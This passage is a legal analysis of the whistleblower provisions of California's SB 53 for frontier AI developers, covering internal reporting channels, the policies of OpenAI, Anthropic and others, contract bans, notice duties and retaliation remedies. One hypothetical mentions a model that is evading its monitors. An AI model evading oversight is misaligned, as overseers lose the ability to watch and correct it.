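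Trying to identify who wrote an anonymous report can also hurt the company's legal position. If the company dismisses the whistleblower, she has to connect the dismissal to her report, and the company's easiest defense is that it didn't know she wrote it. Emails from an investigator trying to identify her would weaken that defense.

What happens to a report also depends on who reads it first. The act does not define "reasonable", so the company may give the channel to its own lawyers. The Institute for Law & AI objects that these lawyers owe their duty to the company, not the whistleblower, and that an executive in charge of the channel could be the subject of a complaint. A company lawyer might still get the monitoring fixed quickly, since a known breach of the framework is a legal risk, but might also treat the report mainly as the first document in a lawsuit. The company could then claim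 *attorney–client privilege*, the rule that keeps confidential legal advice out of court, over its discussions of her case. The privilege that Out of Control proposed for the quarterly reports could likewise deprive a dismissed employee of her best evidence.

The first monthly update is due around 3 March, a week after the release. A good investigator would act sooner, but the law sets no faster timetable for urgent reports. The quarter ends on 31 March, so the directors may not learn of the gap until April. They can then order a fix or question the chief executive, but the law does not require them to do anything or to tell the state.

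The exception for accused officers and directors also would not help her, because her manager is not an officer or director. Nothing prevents the investigators from showing him her report in February.

She does not have to wait for any of this. The skipped sessions are probably a breach of the framework, and section 1107.1 would protect her if she went to the Attorney General on 4 February. If she waits, the updates may strengthen her position, because a message admitting the gap and announcing no action would be better evidence of a breach than the logs alone.

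### A good-faith report without reasonable cause

The engineer in that example had seen the logs. An engineer who only heard a story at lunch can also use the channel, but the act may leave her unprotected if she does. Section 1107.1(a), which bans retaliation, requires reasonable cause. The Institute for Law & AI points out that if the company discovers who she is and dismisses her, she has no claim under that subdivision, even though she used the process properly. Section 1102.5 does not help her either, since it also requires reasonable cause. Elsewhere in the same analysis, the Institute writes that SB 53 clearly prohibits retaliation against those qualified to use the channel. That is too strong, because some of them may lack reasonable cause.

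Her best argument would be that a process is not "reasonable" if the company may punish people for using it. The Legislature might have meant the lower standard to encourage early warnings, and a channel that could get honest people fired would defeat that purpose. The company would answer that the Legislature wrote two standards into one section and must have intended the difference.

Even an employee with reasonable cause is protected only if she reports to a recipient on the section's list. A compliance officer who opens anonymous messages may have no authority over her and may not be a covered employee, and an outside provider certainly does not qualify. She could argue that the provider only carries the message and that the company must pass it to its officers, who have authority over her. That argument should succeed, but the drafters could have avoided the question by adding the channel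 to the list. If she reports a breach, the longer list in section 1102.5 makes it easier for her to qualify.

Some advisers tell insiders to be wary of internal channels in general. *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, cites two figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). About 75 percent of successful SEC whistleblowers had reported internally first, as had 95 percent of those in documented retaliation cases. If both figures described the same population, people who reported internally first would face about six times the retaliation risk of those who didn't. The populations differ, so this multiple is only a rough illustration. A higher risk is still plausible, because a company can hardly punish someone for a report it doesn't know about.

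Section 1107.1 protects a covered employee with reasonable cause even if she reports only to her manager. By contrast, the US Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty* that the federal Dodd-Frank Act's ban on retaliation does not protect a whistleblower who has reported internally but not to the SEC.

### OpenAI's policy

SB 53 does not require a company to publish its whistleblowing policy. In July 2025, AIWI began a campaign, with more than 35 signatories, to persuade AI companies to publish theirs voluntarily. The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* reports that one unnamed company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter.

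OpenAI had already published a three-page policy in October 2024, after the scandal over its exit agreements. Reports could go to the legal team, which Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticized as a major conflict of interest because the same lawyers would defend the company. The 13-page policy of January 2026 puts the Compliance team in charge of the Integrity Line and of reviewing reports.

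The new policy covers far more people than the act does, including interns, agents, contractors and anyone else who provides services to OpenAI. They may raise any good-faith concern that the company's technology could harm customers, other people or society, so an engineer who expects three deaths can use the policy even though the act's threshold is more than 50. OpenAI also promises not to retaliate against people who go to an outside authority without telling the company first, and the policy lists the Attorney General's hotline as one option.

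AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls the policy the most comprehensive at any frontier AI company and finds that it at least partly addresses eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations. AIWI infers from the channel's open access that OpenAI may regard all its employees as covered employees. This reading is generous, because a company can open a channel to everybody without conceding that they all have rights under section 1107.1.

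AIWI also notes that OpenAI's policy does not commit the company to monthly updates or to quarterly reports for officers and directors. OpenAI may do both in practice, and the act does not require it to describe them in a public document. AIWI counts the lack of a separate route for complaints about senior leaders as another gap under SB 53, but the act does not require one. It only excuses the company from sharing such a complaint with the accused person each quarter.

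AIWI credits OpenAI for acknowledging reports within two business days and updating the reporter within 30 days. But both promises appear only in the part of the policy about *misconduct*, which includes breaches of law and company policy. For an *AI safety concern*, OpenAI promises only to tell the reporter when its review has ended, and it says this review is not a formal investigation.

OpenAI lists noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework as an example of an AI safety concern. If SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow that framework, as the Midas Project assumed in its complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, noncompliance also breaks the law. An employee who labels a report a "safety concern" could get a slower and less formal response than one who reports the same facts as misconduct. Whatever the label, a covered employee who uses the channel to report such a breach has a right to monthly updates.

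OpenAI defines good faith as a "reasonable belief" that misconduct may have occurred or that a safety concern needs more attention. An employee has to believe much less under this definition than under the act's test for using the channel, although the wording sounds stricter. She does not need grounds to expect a catastrophe.

It is unclear how far an employee could enforce a company's promise that goes beyond the statute. AIWI warns that internal policies usually create no legal rights unless the company states otherwise, and that American technology companies normally reserve the right to dismiss staff at will. OpenAI's policy may therefore be the main protection for an engineer who expects three deaths and can point to no breach of law, but it may not hold up in court.

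### Anthropic's policy

In December 2025, Anthropic published a policy on reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which sets out its safety commitments. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, welcomed Anthropic's decision to act without direct pressure from regulators. No law required Anthropic to publish the policy, but SB 53's requirement to have an anonymous internal channel took effect about two weeks later.

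Anthropic collects anonymous reports through NAVEX, an outside reporting tool, and sends them to its Responsible Scaling Officer, who at the time was Jared Kaplan. Reports about the officer go to the company's president. The officer understands the commitments, and sending reports to him avoids the problem of a channel run by lawyers. However, his job is to apply the policy that the employee believes the company has broken, so he may be judging his own work even when the report doesn't accuse him.

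Anthropic wrote the policy for employees and board members, but AIWI reads it as also open to research partners and organizations that evaluate models. If so, it includes some of the outside evaluators whom SB 53 leaves out. Anthropic has promised to monitor compliance through internal and external reviews. AIWI considers this a first among frontier AI companies, though it had no details of what Anthropic would measure.

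The published policy covers only breaches of the RSP. The act's channel must also accept covered employees' reports of dangers that the RSP does not address and of false statements to the state about an incident. Anthropic says that other policies, which were not public when AIWI reviewed this one, handle other kinds of wrongdoing. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* page describes three routes for safety concerns: an emergency alert system, a general forum and an anonymous channel reserved for potential breaches of its RSP commitments.

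### Google, Meta and xAI

*Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, names Google, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic as developers under the California and European rules. Meta is probably a large developer too. In late January 2026, AIWI reported that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not yet published their whistleblowing policies.

Google and xAI had at least described their whistleblowing policies in surveys. In its answers to the Future of Life Institute's *Survey Responses* (2025) that July, xAI confirmed that it had a policy and said it kept the policy private because it "only applies to xAI employees". That is a weak reason, since job applicants and outside critics might want to read the policy even if they cannot use it.

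The Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) scored the companies' policies on about 30 criteria, apparently from zero to ten. Google averaged 4.9, OpenAI 4.8, Anthropic 4.7, Meta 2.2 and xAI 1.0. The scores predate OpenAI's new policy and the publication of Anthropic's, so the table uses them only for the three companies that had published nothing.

| Company | Scope | Anonymity | Recipient | Protection |
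|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** (public, January 2026) | Staff, contractors and other service providers; misconduct and any AI safety concern | Anonymous line with replies | Compliance, which may involve senior leaders or a board committee | Ban on retaliation for good-faith reports, internal or to authorities |
| **Anthropic** (partly public, December 2025) | Employees, board members and apparently research partners; breaches of the RSP only | Anonymous reports through NAVEX | Responsible Scaling Officer, or the president if the report concerns that officer | Ban on retaliation for reports about the RSP; other policies not public |
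| **Google** (not public in January 2026) | People 10/10; subjects 8/10 | 10/10 | Not public; separate route for reports about executives 10/10 | List of banned reprisals 10/10; confidentiality 2/10 |
| **Meta** (not public in January 2026) | People 2/10; subjects 5/10 | 10/10 | Not public; separate route for reports about executives 5/10 | List of banned reprisals 0/10; confidentiality 8/10 |
| **xAI** (not public in January 2026) | People 2/10; subjects 7/10 | 5/10 | Not public; separate route for reports about executives 0/10 | List of banned reprisals 0/10; confidentiality 0/10 |

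These scores are hard to interpret because the Future of Life Institute had to rely partly on companies' own accounts of documents that outsiders could not read. A low score may mean that a company has a poor policy or that it revealed little. In 2025, for example, Meta scored zero on all four points about AI safety, such as protection for reporting breaches of a safety framework. In the July 2026 index it scored ten on three of them. Meta may have improved its policy, but it also answered the 2026 survey, and it is not listed among the companies whose answers the Institute printed in 2025.

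OpenAI's scores also show how quickly such assessments go out of date. In 2025 it received ten out of ten for protecting employees who go to the media after other routes have failed or when the danger is imminent. Its January 2026 policy lists media leaks as misconduct and mentions limited protection for public disclosure only in an appendix for the European Union. In 2026 OpenAI scored two out of ten for protecting reports that a company had deceived evaluators, regulators or the public, or had suppressed test results. Some of that conduct would breach SB 53's ban on false statements, so a covered employee could report it under the statute whatever the policy says.

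In 2025 no company scored any points for a right to appeal the outcome of an investigation, for measuring how well its system worked, or for having outsiders certify it. SB 53 does not require any of these.

The act also gives outsiders no way to check whether Google, Meta and xAI run a channel that meets its terms. The duty to run the channel is in the Labor Code, and the act's civil penalties do not cover it. Employees are therefore most likely to notice if a company has no channel or skips the monthly updates.

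A good written policy may also be of little use if employees have reason to fear the company. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute judged that Meta's policy scores were reasonable but that the company had undermined them by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook who had written a critical memoir.

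## Contracts that silence employees, and the notice they must receive

The agreement Meta enforced against Wynn-Williams was a private contract. Such a contract can silence an employee before she reports anything, so her employer never has to punish her. The California Labor Code's *Section 1102.5* (2024) forbids employers to "make, adopt, or enforce any rule, regulation, or policy" that prevents a protected report, but it does not mention contracts.

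An early version of SB 53 used the same wording. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* warned that this wording would probably not cover a nondisclosure agreement with an individual employee unless the agreement came from a broader company policy. The enacted section 1107.1 explicitly covers contracts, so a frontier developer may not "make, adopt, enforce, or enter into" any rule, policy or contract that stops a covered employee from making a protected report or retaliates against the employee for making one.

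"Make" and "adopt" apply to rules that a company writes for itself, such as a staff handbook, while "enter into" applies to signing contracts, including contracts with parties other than the employee. For example, a developer might promise a business partner that its staff will reveal nothing about a model the two companies are building together. If that promise would stop a covered employee from going to the Attorney General, the developer has violated the section.

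### Agreements signed before 2026

The verb "enforce" matters most for people who already work in the industry. A developer did not violate SB 53 by signing a nondisclosure agreement with an engineer in 2023, before the law existed. But if it sues her under that agreement in 2026 because she warned the Attorney General, it is enforcing a contract that prevents a protected report.

The ban has no cutoff date for contracts. The Legislature could have added one, as it did in another law from the same session. That law voids certain employment contracts that may discourage workers from leaving, but applies only to contracts "entered into on or after January 1, 2026", according to Faegre Drinker's *New California Laws for 2026 and Beyond* (2025).

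A company could object that California courts presume new laws apply only to the future. But a lawsuit filed in 2026 is a new act, so a court can apply the ban to it without making the ban retroactive to 2023. The company could also cite the US Constitution, which forbids states from impairing existing contracts. Courts generally uphold laws that do so if they are reasonable and serve a significant public purpose, and this one takes away only a small part of what the company bargained for.

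It is less clear what counts as enforcing an agreement. Suing an employee or withholding money from her would count. A lawyer's letter threatening to sue probably would too, but the act does not mention threats, whereas the equivalent US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule does.

A company that leaves an old agreement in its files is probably not enforcing it, so SB 53 does not seem to require developers to rewrite or withdraw old agreements. The act would not have required the letter OpenAI sent to former employees in 2024 to release them from their non-disparagement terms.

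### Reports protected by section 1102.5

Section 1107.1(b) also bans contracts that prevent a covered employee from making a disclosure protected under section 1102.5. The ban covers reports about any law, including wage and securities laws, and reports to agencies such as OES that section 1107.1 does not list as recipients.

Subdivision (b) only forbids developers to "enter into" such contracts, so it does not affect the enforcement of old ones. If the engineer with the 2023 agreement reports unpaid overtime, she would have to argue that the agreement was a standard form and therefore a company "policy" under section 1102.5. She would be in a stronger position if she had signed a new stock agreement in 2026 that repeated the restriction.

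Subdivision (b) also brings in section 1102.5's exception for trade secrets, which subdivision (a) lacks, so a contract that protects only trade secrets might not breach subdivision (b).

Neither subdivision helps an accountant who is not a covered employee. She can use the "policy" argument if everyone at the company signs the same form, but that argument is weak if she negotiated her own exit agreement.

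### Five sample clauses

The wording of these clauses is invented. The table assumes that a covered employee signs them in 2026 while still working for the developer.

| Clause | Does section 1107.1 allow it? | Other law |
|---|---|---|
| "The employee shall disclose no confidential information to any third party." | Not against protected reports; otherwise yes | Trade secret law |
| "The employee shall give the company ten days' notice before contacting a government agency." | Probably not, if the contact is a protected report | SEC rules, for reports to the SEC |
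| "The company will pay $200,000 if the employee discusses its safety practices with nobody." | Not against protected reports; otherwise yes | State rules on separation agreements |
| "The employee forfeits her vested equity if she disparages the company." | Yes for public criticism; no for a critical report to the Attorney General | The same state rules, which exempt talk of unlawful conduct |
| "An arbitrator shall decide all disputes between the employee and the company." | The section does not mention arbitration | Federal Arbitration Act |

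**The confidentiality clause** covers "any third party," which includes the Attorney General, although it does not mention regulators and the company could say it never meant to stop anyone from contacting one. The company could also argue that a clause no court would enforce prevents nothing, but that argument is weak because it would leave the ban on entering into such contracts with almost no effect. The Institute points out that a nondisclosure agreement can be a powerful deterrent even when a court might refuse to enforce it.

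The SEC often charges companies whose broad agreements lack an exception for reports to the agency, and lawyers for the OpenAI whistleblowers told the SEC in 2024 that the company's agreements broke SEC rules. A developer can avoid the problem by adding a sentence that exempts protected reports, but it should not simply copy the sample sentence from California's Silenced No More Act of 2021, a law on workplace secrecy. According to Littler's *Here We Go Again*, that sentence allows employees to disclose "information about unlawful acts in the workplace". An engineer who read it could reasonably conclude that she was still forbidden to report a danger that broke no law.

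Even without a contract, the company could sue over the loss of its trade secrets. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act gives immunity to a person who discloses a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if her sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An engineer who sends the Attorney General test results showing that her company broke its safety framework should have immunity. If the results show a danger but no violation of law, the federal immunity does not cover her. She could argue that a lawsuit over her report was retaliation under SB 53, but a state law probably cannot take away the company's right to sue under a federal one.

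A contract clause that requires an employee to give the company ten days' notice before reporting would delay her report and reveal who is about to make it, which would defeat the purpose of letting her go straight to the state. Although the clause does not forbid the report outright, it prevents her from reporting during those ten days, so a court would probably refuse to enforce it. A clause requiring the company's permission would be an even clearer breach. It is less clear how a court would treat a duty to tell the company afterwards, since she would already have made her report.

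The section makes no exception for the severance clause, even though the employee gets something in return. California's Civil Code also provides that a private agreement cannot override a law made for a public reason, and this ban protects the public as well as the employee. The company might instead let her report but demand its $200,000 back if she does. That would be retaliation, because the contract would take money from her for making a protected report, even though the company would say that she remained free to speak.

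An employee can probably still accept payment for other things, such as staying silent to the press about lawful matters or giving up her own legal claims against the company. California law forbids employers to demand that employees give up their rights under the state's fair employment law in exchange for a raise or bonus, but SB 53 has no equivalent rule.

State law also regulates how an employer obtains an employee's signature. Crowell & Moring's *California Implements Greater Restrictions on Employee Settlement, Separation and Other Employment Agreements* explains that the employer must tell her she may consult a lawyer and give her reasonable time to decide. She may sign sooner, but the employer may not pressure her to do so by threatening to withdraw the offer. Littler notes that these rules do not apply to a negotiated settlement of a claim she has already filed. Section 1107.1 has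 no exception for settlements, so a covered employee who settles a lawsuit should still be able to repeat her warning to the Attorney General.

### Non-disparagement and equity

The equity clause resembles the OpenAI exit terms that prompted much of this legislation, but SB 53 forbids only part of it. The act does not protect public statements, which make up most criticism, so a developer can still ask a covered employee to promise not to criticize it on television. The developer cannot apply that promise to a report telling the Attorney General that its safety tests are worthless, if the report meets the section's other conditions.

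The Silenced No More Act lets an employee say more when the company may have broken the law. As Seyfarth explains, a non-disparagement agreement that an employer imposes as a condition of employment, or includes in a separation agreement, must let her discuss conduct she has reason to believe is unlawful. This exception applies no matter whom she tells. It is uncertain how well it fits AI safety, because a court would have to decide whether, for example, a false statement in a system card is an unlawful act "in the workplace". The exception would not cover criticism of a lawful but reckless release.

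SB 53 lists no forms of retaliation, whether they affect salary, benefits or equity. The San Francisco Public Press wrote that the act protects salary and benefits but does not address the equity clawbacks that William Saunders described to the Senate. But if a company canceled an engineer's vested shares because she made a protected report, a court would very likely treat that as retaliation, just as it would a pay cut.

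The newspaper also misread section 1107.2 as a limit on what a whistleblower could sue to recover. The section excludes lost equity value from property damage, but this only affects which harms count toward definitions such as catastrophic risk, which has a $1 billion threshold. The transparency chapter contains the same rule even though it gives employees no right to sue. An engineer who lost $2 million in vested shares through retaliation could therefore claim the value of those shares.

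### Mandatory arbitration

If a company punishes an employee for reporting, an arbitration clause sends her case to a private arbitrator instead of a judge and jury, usually out of public view. The clause does not stop her from reporting. Luskin writes that SB 53 permits such clauses, though more precisely it leaves the question to other law. Luskin also writes that the proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would void them.

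The Institute had recommended stronger wording, modeled on the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act, under which an employee's rights may not be waived by any agreement, "including by a predispute arbitration agreement". California might have gained little by copying it, because the Federal Arbitration Act generally requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements and overrides state laws that single them out. Only Congress could reliably exempt AI whistleblowers from such agreements.

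An arbitration clause can breach section 1107.1 if it includes a secrecy rule. For example, if documents in the arbitration showed that the company had lied about a bioweapons test, a secrecy rule that kept the employee from giving this information to the Attorney General would breach the section by preventing a protected report.

### The notice

An engineer who signed a strict nondisclosure agreement in 2023 might never learn that the company can no longer enforce all of it against her. Section 1107.1(d) requires every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, to give its covered employees "clear notice" of their rights and responsibilities under the section. Those rights include the contract ban, so the notice should arguably explain that an old nondisclosure agreement does not block protected reports.

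The California Legislature described two ways to give notice and required "either":

- **A standing notice:** the developer displays it at all times in every workplace, gives an equivalent notice to new covered employees, and periodically gives one to those who work remotely.
- **A yearly notice:** the developer sends written notice to each covered employee at least once a year and makes sure that all of them receive and acknowledge it.

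Greenberg Traurig presents both notice methods as requirements and says they apply to all employees, so a company that followed its summary would do more than the law demands. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) correctly describes the methods as alternatives and limits the duty to covered employees.

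SB 1047 would have presumed that a developer had complied if it used one of two methods similar to those in SB 53. SB 53 has no such presumption and requires clear notice, "including by" one of its listed methods, so a company that posted an incomprehensible page of legal text might still be in breach.

California employers must already display a general whistleblower poster, which Cal Poly (2024) includes among its workplace notices. That poster cannot replace the SB 53 notice, because the California Labor Commissioner's Office version includes the older ban on rules, regulations and policies that prevent whistleblowing but not the newer ban on contracts that do so.

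### Deciding who must receive it

The yearly method requires an acknowledgment from every covered employee, so a developer must decide who is covered to know whether it has them all. A poster reaches everyone who passes it, but a developer that uses one still needs to know which of its new hires and remote workers are covered.

As the Institute for Law & AI notes, the term "covered employee" can be read narrowly or broadly, so a company takes a risk whether or not it notifies an employee whose status is unclear. If it doesn't notify a security engineer and a court later decides that she was covered, it has failed to give her the required notice, but if it does notify her, she can later use the notice against it.

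A developer could avoid deciding which employees are covered by sending the notice to all its staff and explaining that section 1107.1 protects employees with certain responsibilities. This would satisfy the notice duty, and employees outside the safety team would learn that such rights exist, but each would still have to work out whether she was covered. A more helpful notice would list the jobs the company considers covered and mention that section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports lawbreaking.

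The list also goes out of date as employees' duties change. A researcher whose manager asks her in March to investigate a model that is evading its monitors may become a covered employee that day. If the company sends its yearly notice every January, she could wait ten months to receive it, although the general duty to notify "all covered employees" suggests the company should tell her sooner.

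## What happens when an employer retaliates

Suppose an engineer at a large frontier developer tests models for biological risks and earns $400,000 a year. On 2 March she writes to the Attorney General that a model due for release in June can guide an amateur through making a pathogen. The company has published accurate test results and followed its framework, so the danger she reports involves no violation of law. On 10 April the Attorney General's office sends the company questions that make it obvious who wrote the letter. Her manager messages a colleague that the engineer cannot stay on the team after that. On 20 April the company dismisses her, citing two missed deadlines and a smaller budget.

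The company may argue that she was not a covered employee, or that she had no reasonable cause to believe the danger existed. If she wins on those points, the case depends on why the company dismissed her.

### Proving the reason for the dismissal

Section 1107.1(g) splits the burden of proof. The engineer must first show by a *preponderance of the evidence* (that is, more likely than not) that her letter was a *contributing factor* in her dismissal, though it need not have been the main reason. *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc.* (Kruger, 2022), a California Supreme Court decision on the parallel rule for section 1102.5, quotes a federal court's definition of a contributing factor as anything that "tends to affect in any way the outcome of the decision".

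The manager's message would probably be enough to show that the letter influenced the engineer's dismissal. Without it, she could point out that the company dismissed her ten days after learning of the letter, that her earlier reviews were good, or that colleagues who missed deadlines kept their jobs. She would still have to show that the letter influenced the people who dismissed her, which is hard if they did not know about it.

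The company must then prove by *clear and convincing evidence* that it would have dismissed her anyway, for "legitimate, independent reasons". That standard requires a high probability, according to a note by the law firm AALRR, *California Supreme Court Confirms Worker Friendly Evidentiary Standard for Whistleblower Retaliation Claims*. The law sets no percentage, but a jury that saw a 60 percent chance that the company would have cut her job anyway should still find for her.

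The company must show that it would have dismissed her over the deadlines, not just that it could have. A January list of planned job cuts with her name on it would be strong evidence of this, because the company drew it up before she wrote her letter. A list from 15 April would be much weaker evidence.

### Why the ordinary test is harder for employees

Some California courts required more from whistleblowers until Wallen Lawson's lawsuit changed that. Lawson managed a sales territory for the paint maker PPG and stocked its products in Lowe's stores. He alleged that in spring 2017 his supervisor, Clarence Moore, ordered him to tint slow-selling paint to shades that customers had not ordered. Lowe's would then have to sell the paint at a deep discount, and PPG would not have to buy it back.

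Lawson made two anonymous complaints to PPG's ethics hotline and told Moore that he would not take part. PPG investigated and eventually told Moore to stop, but Moore remained Lawson's supervisor and still oversaw his evaluations. Lawson often missed his sales targets, his evaluation scores had dropped, and PPG had put him on an improvement plan that spring. Some months later, Moore and his own supervisor recommended firing Lawson, and PPG did.

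The federal trial judge applied a test from *McDonnell Douglas*, a 1973 decision of the US Supreme Court about job discrimination. It has three steps:

1. The employee makes a basic showing of retaliation.
2. The employer gives a legitimate reason for what it did.
3. The employee proves that this reason is a *pretext*, or cover, for retaliation.

The judge found too little evidence that Lawson's poor results were a pretext for retaliation and ended the case without a trial. On appeal, the federal Ninth Circuit asked the California Supreme Court which test governed claims under section 1102.5.

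Kruger wrote for a unanimous court that the governing standard was the contributing-factor test in section 1102.6 of the Labor Code. The Legislature had added that section in 2003, after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, to encourage employees to report wrongdoing earlier. The *McDonnell Douglas* test is meant to identify the one true reason for a dismissal, she wrote, but employers can have several. Under section 1102.6, an employee can meet her burden even if the employer's stated reason was genuine, as long as retaliation also contributed.

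The difference could decide the engineer's case. If she did miss two deadlines and they did annoy her manager, she might be unable to prove pretext. Under the contributing-factor test, she can concede both points and still win. That test is also easier to meet than the one for discrimination cases with mixed motives, in which an employee must show that discrimination was "a substantial factor" in the decision.

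PPG warned that the easier test would send too many meritless claims to trial. Kruger replied that an employer can ask a judge to end the case before trial by showing that it would have made the same decision anyway, and that PPG should take its complaint about the standard to the Legislature. The Ninth Circuit then sent Lawson's case back to the trial court, which still had to decide it under the right test, according to National Law Review's *California Supreme Court Ruling Affords Whistleblowers Greater Protection from Retaliation*.

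SB 53 copies section 1102.6 almost word for word, so courts will very likely apply *Lawson* to section 1107.1. The copied text requires the employee to show that "an activity proscribed by this section" contributed to the employer's action. Read literally, this is circular, because section 1107.1 proscribes the employer's retaliation, not the employee's report. Kruger read the same words in section 1102.6 as referring to the employee's whistleblowing.

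### Getting the job back before trial

By the time of trial, the company would probably have released the model, and the engineer's colleagues would have seen what happened to her after she reported it. Section 1107.1(h) therefore lets her ask a superior court for a temporary order once she has begun a lawsuit or an administrative proceeding. The order might require the company to reinstate her.

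The employee may file in any county where the violation allegedly occurred, or where "the person resides or transacts business". Luskin takes this to include the county where the employee lives. But the law's next paragraph requires the employee to serve notice on "the person", so the term almost certainly means the company.

The court "shall" issue appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred. This is a lower standard than the engineer must meet at trial. In an ordinary lawsuit, a judge weighs each side's chances of winning and the harm each would suffer, and an employer can argue that back pay would make up for a lost job later. That argument is weaker under section 1107.1, because the court must also consider the chilling effect on other covered employees. A colleague who watched the engineer lose her job might keep quiet about the next dangerous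 model, and paying the engineer two years later would not undo that.

The judge keeps some discretion over what relief to order. If the company had a real security concern about giving her access to unreleased models, the judge might order it to keep paying her while she stayed at home. The section also refers to relief that is "just and proper", so the company could argue that reasonable cause alone does not oblige the judge to act, though the word "shall" makes that argument difficult.

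A temporary order lasts until a court or agency decides the case, unless the judge sets another end date. If the Labor Commissioner issues a citation and the company challenges it, the order can last until that review ends. The court may then issue a longer injunction. The company can still discipline or dismiss the employee for conduct unrelated to her claim, such as falsifying expenses after she returns.

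In California, an appeal normally suspends enforcement of the order being appealed, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee explained in its analysis of the bill. Without an exception, a company could appeal an order to reinstate a whistleblower and keep her from returning to work until the appeal ended. Section 1107.1(i) provides that exception. An earlier bill before the California Legislature (2017) proposed similar injunctions for employees in general, also with no suspension during an appeal.

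### What money she can recover

Courts may award reasonable attorney's fees to a plaintiff who wins under section 1107.1, which could decide whether she finds a lawyer. The section gives the company no matching right to recover its fees from her if she loses. It does not mention damages, back pay or a fixed penalty, and whether she can get them depends partly on what she reported.

| Remedy | She reported a danger that breaks no law | She reported a breach of the transparency chapter |
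|---|---|---|
| Temporary order | Yes | Yes |
| Attorney's fees | At the court's discretion | At the court's discretion |
| Damages under the Labor Code | Probably, but the text does not name them | Yes, through section 1102.5 |
| Penalty of up to $10,000 | Doubtful | Yes, through section 1102.5 |
| Complaint to the Labor Commissioner | Uncertain | Yes, through section 1102.5 |
| Damages for wrongful dismissal | Probably | Probably |

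**Damages.** Kruger wrote that an employee injured by retaliation under section 1102.5 may sue for damages, and cited section 1105. *Section 1105* of the California Labor Code (2023) preserves an employee's right to recover for injury "suffered through a violation of this chapter", meaning Chapter 5, which includes section 1102.5. The Legislature put section 1107.1 in a new Chapter 5.1, so section 1105 does not literally cover it.

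The company would argue that the Legislature listed the remedies it wanted and left damages out. The bill's history gives this argument some support. The California Senate Judiciary Committee described the March 2025 version as allowing injunctive relief and attorney's fees for an employee who won, and did not mention damages.

The engineer has the better argument, though. Section 1107.1 refers to a "civil action" and sets out who must prove what. A trial over why a company dismissed someone would be odd if the winner could not recover her lost pay. California's Civil Code also gives anyone harmed by another's unlawful act a general right to compensation, and the act states that its remedies add to those available under other state laws.

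**The $10,000 penalty** is harder to extend to section 1107.1. The California Labor Code imposes it for each violation "of this section", meaning section 1102.5, and courts tend to read penalties narrowly. The Institute for Law & AI assumes that the penalty applies to SB 53's whistleblower provisions. CEB's *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit Within California's TFAIA*, a guide for lawyers, likewise says that developers who retaliate face the consequences in section 1102.5. Neither discusses the wording. They are right about an employee who reports a breach of law, because section 1102.5 protects her too, but probably wrong about the engineer.

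The engineer might get the same sum under section 98.6, which the California Labor Commissioner's Office's *Laws that Prohibit Retaliation and Discrimination* describes as protecting employees who exercise any of their rights under the Labor Code. That section carries a penalty of up to $10,000 and presumes retaliation if the employer acts within 90 days. The company dismissed her 49 days after she wrote her letter. It would answer that the Legislature gave AI whistleblowers their own rules of proof and could have included the presumption.

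**Wrongful dismissal.** California courts have long allowed employees to sue over dismissals that violate a fundamental public policy. Luskin thinks it is unclear whether SB 53 preserves these claims, because they come from court decisions rather than a statute. It probably does, since the act does not limit "any rights or remedies under existing law". The engineer could recover damages for lost pay and emotional distress, and punitive damages if the company acted with malice, oppression or fraud. She could cite section 1107.1 as the source of the public policy.

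Luskin goes further, arguing that this rule gives AI employees significant rights without SB 53's burdens. That is too optimistic for employees outside the protected class. James Carter, the basketball coach, brought such a claim and lost because no statute supported it. An accountant at the engineer's company who reported the same lawful danger would face the same problem.

The rule is also limited to dismissals. If the company had demoted the engineer or cut her pay, she would have neither this claim nor one under section 1102.5. Whether section 1107.1 allows damages would then matter a great deal.

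### Complaining to the Labor Commissioner

An employee who cannot afford a lawsuit may prefer to complain to the state's Labor Commissioner. *Section 98.7* of the California Labor Code (2024) gives employees one year from the violation to file, or longer for good cause. An investigator looks into the complaint, and the Commissioner must announce a decision within a year of filing. If the Commissioner finds a violation, the company may have to reinstate the employee and pay her lost wages with interest. If the company does not comply within 30 days, the Commissioner must sue.

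This procedure would solve much of the engineer's damages problem, because section 98.7 itself provides for lost wages. But it applies only to laws "under the jurisdiction of the Labor Commissioner". SB 53 seems to treat section 1107.1 as one of them, since it mentions administrative proceedings, citations and the Commissioner's review process. Yet in July 2026, section 1107.1 was missing from the California Labor Commissioner's Office's list of the retaliation laws it enforces. The office may not have updated the list, but anyone who relied on it could conclude that the office does not handle these complaints.

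### How long she has to sue

Luskin criticizes SB 53 for not setting a time limit for lawsuits. Courts would have to apply California's general limits, which are usually three years for a claim created by statute, two years for wrongful dismissal and one year for a penalty payable to an individual. The engineer lost her job on 20 April, so she would be safest suing before the next 20 April. She has the same deadline for a complaint to the Labor Commissioner.

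According to the California Labor Commissioner's Office's *How to file a retaliation/discrimination complaint* (2026), a worker who misses the Commissioner's deadline may still be able to file a private lawsuit. She does not have to complain to the Commissioner before suing, but if she does, the complaint pauses the time limit for a lawsuit until the Commissioner decides. If she files both, the Commissioner may close the investigation.

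### The penalties the state can seek

The California Legislature set penalties of up to $1 million per violation of the transparency chapter for large developers that fail to publish or transmit a required document, make a prohibited false statement, fail to report an incident, or fail to comply with their own framework. CEB expects enforcement agencies to treat retaliation as a serious obstruction of the law, which would increase the risk of statutory penalties. But the act does not list retaliation among these violations, so the Attorney General cannot seek the $1 million penalty for retaliation alone.

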